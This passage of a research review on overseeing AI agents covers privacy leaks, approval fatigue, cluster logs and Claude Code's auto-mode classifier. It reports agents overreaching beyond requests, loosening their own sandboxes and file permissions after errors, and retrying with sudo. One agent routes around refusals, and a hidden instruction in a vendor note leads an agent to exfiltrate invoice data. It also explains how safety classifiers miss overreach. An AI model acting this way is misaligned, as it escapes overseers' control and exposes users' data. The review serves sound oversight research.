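GPT-5.4 leaked almost as rarely as Claude Opus 4.7, but partly because it refused so many requests.

These rates are much too high to use as estimates of everyday risk, because Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search program that favoured situations in which trial agents completed the task and leaked. The comparison between models is more useful, although a model with a low rate may leak more often when it has to operate the apps itself. In a smaller experiment of that kind, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message.

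In one of those runs, the user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to check the to-do list and send her what remained. The agent sent all 12 items, including entries about the vet and the dry-cleaner. Goel and Gurevych count this as a serious leak, but the agent arguably did what the user asked. An administrator's instruction to "send the vendor the logs" would be ambiguous in the same way.

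### Remedies and their cost

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides data before the model sees it. An agent that operates a web page often sends the model a structured description of everything on the screen. MINIM runs on the user's device and gives each element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. It removes elements that score below 1 for necessity. If a remaining element scores at least 5 for sensitivity, MINIM masks the sensitive content but leaves the element in place. It keeps everything else unchanged. If the user asks for a reply to an email while a notification shows a login code, the model should never receive the code.

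In training, MINIM's errors in n count for more on elements that are sensitive but irrelevant. The weight of an error is

1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10),

where λ is a number the developers choose. An error on an irrelevant login code, with s = 10 and n = 0, has a weight of 1 + λ. An error on a menu label with s = 0 has a weight of 1.

In 662 test cases on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, MINIM reduced the leakage of irrelevant sensitive content to 10.1 per cent of what the full screen would have leaked, while keeping 94.9 per cent of the elements the tasks needed. It kept every needed element in transactions and security tasks but only 91.6 per cent in information-finding tasks. The lower figure is a concern for fault-finding, where the crucial line may look irrelevant at first. Yu and colleagues did not have agents carry out the tasks with the reduced view, so its effect on task completion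 is unknown.

Another remedy is a gate, which decides whether each tool call may run. Lee and colleagues tested gates on 5,188 calls DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. When DeepSeek judged its own calls, it allowed 0.9 per cent of the needless ones and blocked 1.3 per cent of the needed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the needless calls and blocked 0.6 per cent of the needed ones. Both gates used the same rule the researchers had used to label the tasks, so a gate without such a clear rule would probably make more mistakes.

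Wang and Zhang's remedy checks messages before they leave. A model lists the information the agent has read, then allows each item in a proposed message, makes it vaguer, or blocks it. This reduced leaks from 46.8 to 17.8 per cent of tasks, while average helpfulness fell only from 2.60 to 2.59 on a three-point scale. Some messages still failed, including one so vague that it answered nothing. The agents still read 74.2 per cent of the protected facts, so the check mainly protects people from disclosure to the wrong recipient and does little to stop agents from reading their data.

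A privacy filter that doesn't know the task can severely impair an agent's work. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private items from three agents' drafts. Leaks fell from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but the share of messages that included everything required also fell, from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent. In *ToolMinimize*, agents completed only 3 per cent of tasks under a strict privacy checker, but completed all of them when just the unnecessary items were removed from each call.

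Written instructions reduced leaks much more in some tests than in others. A general privacy prompt reduced leaks in Wang and Zhang's tasks only from 46.8 to 43.0 per cent. In PrivacyPeek, an instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's needless reading from 48.2 to 36.5 per cent of cases. But three prompts that Goel and Gurevych tried reduced leaks from 37.7 per cent to between 12.5 and 15.4 per cent, and the agents completed more tasks. One of these prompts made the agent name the recipient, and what that recipient could properly receive, before it wrote anything. Such steps may help more than a general warning. The agents in this test also had an easier job, because they were given all the data and only needed to choose what to send.

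On a server, it can be hard to hide data from the agent without also hiding it from the software that uses it. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) wanted to let a compiler read certain source files but keep a coding agent out of them. Roy examined 15 ways the agent could reach those files and found that a container, permission rules and a sandbox could not distinguish between the programs reading them. A mail server presents the same difficulty because its software has to read every mailbox.

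*AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a coding agent's task needs each file access. The model is instructed to deny access to password and key files unless the task explicitly requires them. An administration agent's task will sometimes require them, such as when it has to repair the login system. The public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include one of Codex opening a file of secrets while exploring a project to fix a test. A later section covers more such records, including keys exposed on a real cluster.

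### What carries over to logs, mail servers and shared files

No published test appears to measure whether an agent keeps out of private data while it works on system logs, a mail server or a shared file system. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) compares 13 privacy tests or families of tests, none of which covers these systems. Wang and Zhang include an email service, but their agents use it as office staff would and do not administer the server.

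A few tests come close to measuring whether agents keep out of private data. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which a support agent must keep personal data out of its notes on a ticket. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) has an agent change an employee's manager in a company directory, using either the standard tool or one with master credentials. This is an administrator's task, but it tests how much privilege the agent uses rather than whose data it reads.

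*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, notes that logs can contain user names, network addresses and occasionally personal data. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis from logs, treats such data as a reason to run the model in-house. This keeps the logs away from an outside company, but the agent still reads just as much of them.

Some findings should still apply to system administration. An agent can read something and not report it, so an organisation that sees only incident reports can't know whose files the agent opened. The organisation also needs a record of the agent's commands and their output. Agents will probably read some private data needlessly wherever it is mixed with useful data, and models will probably differ widely in this.

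The exact percentages from PrivacyPeek don't apply to servers. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files usually have no access rules for individual records, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. That could make needless reading more common on a server than in PrivacyPeek, where agents could always make a narrow request. But it could also be less common, because many maintenance tasks don't require opening files.

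PrivacyPeek's definition of need would also have to change. A test case about a scholarship report can list the facts the report requires. An administrator tracing a fault has to read the logs to learn which one contains the cause, and several will turn out to be irrelevant. A fair test would judge each read by what the agent knew at the time. Researchers could plant false personal details in mailboxes and home folders, as Lee and colleagues did in patient records, and then create a mail delay that can be traced from the headers alone. They could count how many of the planted details the agent's commands print before it finds the fault.

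## Experiments and interviews with people who approve agents' actions

Most guidelines rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. In experiments, people approve many unwanted actions from the start, even when they have fewer than 20 requests to consider. Turan, by contrast, assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes.

### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading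 the user's private messages.

The participants worked in three groups:

- Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- Under automated review, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- Under standing rules, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

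| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on.

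The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four of theirs. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For access to private information, 23 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only overreach, because every attempt to access private information that day was overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

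Under automated review, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, so seven of the ten prompts in that group were overreach. Participants still approved almost half of the overreach. Sending people fewer and more relevant requests didn't noticeably improve their decisions, though 18 requests in one short session are too few to test Turan's assumption about fatigue.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that call, participants who were asked to approve each action still approved 66 of 204 overreach requests, or about a third. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for things they had said, before the session, the assistant should never do. No participant risked real money or data, so people may be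 more careful with their own accounts.

### Why the approval rates don't show the cause

The agent didn't ask everyone in the standing-rules group about every action. People who felt strongly about their private messages could choose "never", and then they had no request to refuse. The approval rates of 40.3, 46.1 and 66.8 per cent therefore don't establish that writing rules made people more permissive when the agent asked.

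Suppose six out of ten people would let an agent read their messages and four would refuse. If the agent asks all ten, the approval rate is 60 per cent. If three of the four refusers have already set a "never" rule, the agent asks only the other seven. Six of them approve, so the rate rises to 86 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

The share of overreach blocked avoids this problem because it counts all seven actions for every participant. A smaller weakness is that Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2, although only 16 of them had standing rules. The standing-rules design as a whole therefore probably weakened protection. The experiment can't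 show which part of the design was responsible, because the groups differed in both when they made decisions and how many they made.

An IT department that sets "ask before deleting" has likewise only postponed its decision. Yan suggests that a settings page could show examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce. After a person has made the same decision several times, software could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to a particular recipient.

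### What the reviewer sees

Even someone who reads an approval request carefully may not be able to judge the action if the request doesn't show its effects. In 31 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user approved an action after seeing the command but not what it would do to their files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

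Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
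| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The fourth interface showed the consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, however they were arranged. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged version.

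These results give rough estimates of the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action and the chance that she blocks a correct one, both of which appear in the formula for when a check is worthwhile. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the volunteers' rates held, reviewers with the fourth interface would stop about 15 unsafe actions and reject about 139 legitimate ones. With the short description, they would stop 9 and reject about 82. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though, since Hossain and colleagues expect people to get used to approving requests when violations are rare.

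The software behind the fourth interface may be more useful than the interface itself. It records which data went into each file, so it can detect that report.csv contains forbidden rows. In tests with two small language models, Hossain and colleagues also let it block actions without asking anyone. Unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. But the software had a complete record of what the agents did in these tests. When the researchers removed part of that record, the software blocked many actions because it couldn't assess them, and the agent completed only 77 per cent of legitimate tasks as a result.

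### Confidence without detection

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check a coding agent's finished work. They gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, such as a billing function that ignored refunds.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but the extra checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. For instance, rerunning an example that contains no refunds won't show that the code ignores them.

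Other studies have found the same gap between confidence and performance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Yan's participants said they had a high degree of control under all three systems, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

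Users' ratings of an approval request are weak evidence that it works. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used two versions of a consent prompt and rated how well they understood what they were authorising. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for the redesigned version and 4 for the other. Those ratings don't show whether participants would have refused a harmful request.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping is safe on a suspicious checkout page, but an administrator who stops a half-finished repair may leave the server down.

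### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents at work how they handle the agents' requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden, and sorted the answers into themes. They then used the themes to write a survey, which 115 practitioners completed, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so the percentages don't represent the whole profession. The answers are also self-reported, so logs from real products, which the next section covers, are a better guide to how often people approve requests.

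Habit was a common reason for paying less attention. Of those surveyed, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Just under half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee said that they had three hours to deliver something, so they let the agent generate it and shipped it after a test without reading it. In the survey, 42.1 per cent said that they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

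Practitioners were more cautious about actions they might not be able to undo, and 69.2 per cent were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to delete anything necessary personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether and how an action can be reversed.

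Practitioners also considered whether a request fitted the task, and 67.3 per cent were less likely to grant one that didn't. But a permission can cover more than the task it was meant for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others. When another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in some other way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach, such as anything that requires a particular password.

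Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the person approving may have been tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for both Yan's idea of suggesting rules based on past decisions and Microsoft's advice on when to switch to Autonomous mode.

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They found that, besides approving requests, the developers set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the results. These other kinds of oversight matter more if the person has stopped reading the requests.

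### Earlier research on warnings

Security researchers found similar behaviour long before there were AI agents. In Hossain and colleagues' summary of this research, a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell showed that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. This habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it, is an obvious precedent for approval fatigue. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study found that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so inattention isn't inevitable.

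### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

A night's sleep relieves fatigue, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage to the abilities it requires. Users have to do their own work while checking a fast stream of plans, commands and results, so they start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also lose practice at the work itself, the problem that Bainbridge described in plant operators.

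Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer trains a model on approvals as evidence of success, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. The researchers present this as a possible feedback loop and have not observed it in a deployed agent.

Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about chatbots and older forms of automation. The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is stronger than the evidence that they lose them by approving agents' actions. In the short term, people can improve. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how they had done in the first. One session can't show what happens over a year, but the result suggests that feedback on missed errors may be worth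 providing.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that better displays won't solve the problem, because no display can make up for long shifts or for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

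They list several kinds of remedy, for which the evidence varies considerably:

- **Limits on what the agent may do without approval.** Yan's standing rules are one version, and they blocked less overreach than asking about every action. Limits that settle more decisions in advance might do better.
- **Automated checks before human review.** Hossain and colleagues' software prevented most unauthorised actions in simulated runs.
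- **Better interfaces.** Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more facts, but the benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain.
- **Making reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.** Researchers have studied measures of this kind in AI-assisted decision-making, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike them. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tried this.
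- **Breaks, rotation and regular practice without the agent.** The case for these comes mostly from research on other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial with people who approve agents' actions.
- **Monitoring the reviewers.** An organisation could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues also make two new proposals, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as they tire. Both are untested.

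Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second situation. If the effect is real, planting an occasional error would be more useful for measuring a reviewer's attention than for maintaining it.

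Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a United States government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately. Reducing the number of dangerous requests may be more effective than helping people spot them better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

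### What a good approval request must show

Suppose an agent wants to delete old mail from a server that is running out of space. A good request would include:

- **The original instruction, word for word.** The administrator may have written "Free up space, but keep all mail from current staff" several hours earlier.
- **The exact action.** The request gives the command, the folder, and the number and age of the messages. These details should come from the harness, not from the agent's own description.
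- **The consequence in plain words.** For example, "This permanently deletes 40,000 messages from 212 closed accounts, three of which received mail this week." The last detail might reveal that some of the accounts aren't closed.
- **The evidence, and any gaps in it.** The administrator can open the list of accounts and can see that the agent has not checked whether the company's lawyers need any of the mail.
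- **How to undo the action.** The request gives the time of the last complete backup and how long a restore would take.
- **How long the decision can wait.** The request estimates when the disk will fill up.

The harness should run only the action that the administrator approved, and ask again if any detail changes. An administrator who refuses an action should also be able to rule out the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't, for example, try to delete the same mail with a different command.

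Hossain and colleagues tested most of the first four items together. Salerno and colleagues recommend the fifth based on their interviews but did not test it. The sixth follows from Bainbridge's point that people solve problems better when they have time. A request this detailed makes sense for a deletion but not for every restart. Volunteers typically took 33 seconds per request with Hossain and colleagues' fourth interface, and at that rate a hundred requests would take 55 minutes.

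### From volunteers to administrators

Professional administrators are largely missing from these studies. Yan excluded people who worked in software, Hossain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, and Dissanayake and colleagues tested programming skills. Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, added agents to a real incident-support process but studied the quality of runbooks, the written procedures for handling incidents. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) lists as future work a study in which 10 to 15 site reliability engineers would rate the system's output rather than decide whether to let it act.

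Some of Yan's findings probably apply to administrators anyway. A third of the people under per-action approval let the assistant buy a lounge pass that nobody had asked for. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain this, because people need none to see that the pass wasn't requested. Administrators may be just as willing to accept an unrequested action that seems helpful, and just as likely to choose "ask" to keep their options open.

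Lay participants are much poorer substitutes for administrators when a decision requires technical judgement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An administrator should therefore be better than a volunteer at spotting a dangerous command, though even the advanced programmers failed to fix more than two in five defects.

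Administrators have to deal with the consequences of an outage, which should make them more careful than a volunteer with nothing at stake. But they may also see far more requests than Yan's participants did, almost all of them harmless, and habit could make them less careful.

Even software practitioners differ from system administrators in some respects. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1 per cent of practitioners said they would never give an agent root access. That is a sensible rule for a programmer's laptop, but an administrator who followed it couldn't use an agent for many server repairs.

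The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often an administrator would approve a harmful action. The finding that people approve fewer unsafe requests when they can see the original instruction and the earlier steps is more likely to hold for administrators. For a better estimate, researchers could have on-call administrators review an agent's real requests for several months, with a few harmful requests planted among them. The harness would block the planted actions even if someone approved them. The researchers could count how many the administrators caught and check whether they caught fewer over time.

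## Records of agents at work on real systems

Nobody appears to have run a study mainly to follow an operations agent's human supervisors over time, and the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* includes none. But there are records of what agents do on real machines and what their users let them do.

### A month on Harvard's cluster

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measures how people and agents used a computing cluster at Harvard from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Researchers log in to shared machines, edit their files there and submit jobs, which a scheduler runs on more than 1,740 other machines. In those weeks, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. The agents were coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They had only their users' permissions, so they weren't administering the cluster, but they worked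 from a command line on machines that also held other people's files.

Agents on the cluster use their users' accounts, so Zheng and colleagues identified who had issued each command by tracing the chain of programs that led to it. They attributed a command to the agent if the chain led back to a known harness, and to the person if it led back to an interactive terminal with no harness in between. They excluded all other commands. Their monitor read the list of running programs five times a second, so it had only about a one in twenty chance of catching a deletion that took a hundredth of a second. The counts are therefore minimums for both people and agents.

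Users with agents made up 19.5 per cent of those observed and submitted 55.8 per cent of the jobs. The median agent issued 3.53 commands a minute, or one every 17 seconds. The median for people was 0.17, or one every six minutes. Agents also used destructive commands more:

| Command | Average per user, by agents | Average per user, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Forced deletion (`rm -f`) | 100.7 (235 users) | 17.8 (306 users) |
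| Killing a process | 40.1 (140 users) | 3.0 (8 users) |
| Discarding uncommitted work in Git | 8.3 (209 users) | 4.5 (31 users) |

Each average covers only the users for whom the monitor recorded that command at least once, so the average of 3.0 for killing processes comes from eight users.

These figures are less alarming than they look. The `-f` option suppresses `rm`'s confirmation prompts, which an agent would have trouble answering, and many of the deleted files were probably temporary ones the agent had just created. Agents issued commands about 21 times as fast as people but made fewer than six times as many forced deletions per user, so a single agent command may have been less likely than a human one to delete something.

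Agent users may also do different work from other users, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who trains models all day fills the disk with intermediate results and has to delete them with or without an agent. Comparing the same users before and after they adopted agents would partly account for this. More importantly, nobody recorded how many of the deletions did harm. The logs show the command but not whether the file was scrap or the only copy of someone's data. The cluster's staff could get closer to an answer by matching deletions with later requests to restore files from backup.

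Scripts often put a folder's name in a variable and then delete the folder with a command such as `rm -rf $DIR/`, which is dangerous whatever the file. If the variable is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine. Zheng and colleagues found that the variable was empty in 3.5 per cent of uses, but don't give the number of uses. Current Linux versions of `rm` refuse that exact command by default, and an ordinary account can't delete most other people's files. Neither protection would apply to an agent with root access that wrote `rm -rf $DIR/*`.

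### Weakened safeguards and exposed keys

Agents on the cluster sometimes responded to an error by removing the safeguard that caused it. They used `chmod 777`, which lets every user on the machine read and change a file. They switched off the check that confirms a server's identity, retried commands with `sudo` to get administrator rights, and loosened the restrictions on their own sandboxes. One agent started a server that was open to the public internet without a password. Zheng and colleagues don't count these cases, so their work shows only that agents do such things, not how often.

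Agents handled some failures better than people did. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people. But the same readiness to change something after a failure is dangerous when agents change file permissions.

The logs also contain some indirect evidence on privacy. Per user, agents ran 6.7 times as many recursive searches as people and listed whole folder trees 7.9 times as often. On shared storage, a search started high enough in the tree covers every folder the account can read, including any that colleagues forgot to restrict. Zheng and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents read anything private this way.

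In three weeks, 127 exposed API keys were found. API keys are passwords that programs use to reach a service. If an agent types a key as part of a command, other users of the machine may be able to see it in the list of running programs, and it may remain in the command history. People make this mistake too, and without a separate count for people, the figure can't show whether agents make it more often.

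### What users approve

Harvard's logs don't record whether a person approved a command before it ran. Anthropic has that information for Claude Code, but it is measuring its own product and publishes the results partly to promote it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent.

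Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in effect allows anything.

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a user who rejects a plan may just want a better one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change.

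Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

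Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Watching is a poor substitute for approval when the agent is deleting something. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, long enough for two or three commands at the pace of Harvard's agents, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

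### Rare actions that can't be undone

For the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones.

Claude made all these judgements because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the data. When the staff checked its judgements against other data, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. Reversibility is even harder to judge from a single call, because the call may not mention a backup and some of the actions may have been tests.

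If 0.8 per cent is right, the sample still contains nearly 8,000 irreversible actions, and an agent making 200 calls an hour at that rate would take one about every 40 minutes. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The rate could be quite different for an agent that administers a mail server.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

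In auto mode, the harness applies the user's rules first. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, then go ahead without review. The classifier reviews the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same information in the second stage and either clears or blocks the action. The agent receives a reason for each block and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

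Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands. Otherwise the agent could persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text from a web page could reach it directly.

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A drawback of hiding search results from the classifier is that it can't tell whether a job number came from a query or a guess. It therefore blocks such a deletion unless the user has identified the job.

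The classifier requires the user to have authorised an action, even if the action helps with the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server. Anthropic explains that to clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

The default list of blocked actions covers much of an administrator's job. It includes production deployments, changes to domain names, granting permissions, removing machines from a cluster and destroying files that existed before the session. It also includes the `rm -rf "$VAR"` pattern from Harvard when the classifier can't determine what the variable contains. With these defaults, an agent in auto mode can diagnose problems and make minor repairs on its own, but it needs specific instructions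 from a person for larger changes.

The classifier offers less protection against needless reading. Its privacy rules mostly concern where data goes after the agent has read it. In an interactive session, the agent's file tools normally need the user's permission the first time they read something outside the working folders, but one "yes" can permit all later reads of that kind.

Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But the harness shortens long conversations to fit the model's context window, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

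Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, though Anthropic had earlier described such pauses as an important kind of oversight. In its February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached:

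| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents many false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The test also includes only overreach that someone noticed and either refused at the time or flagged later.

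In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic hasn't found a way to fix this without making something else worse.

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a series of customer interviews that Anthropic published, the software company Gusto reports that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but wrongful blocks could produce the same figure, so the figure alone can't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

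### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers to code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being assessed but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers did far worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who refused almost half of the unsafe requests even with the least detailed description. But the volunteers' only task was to judge requests, while the testers were trying to finish some code.

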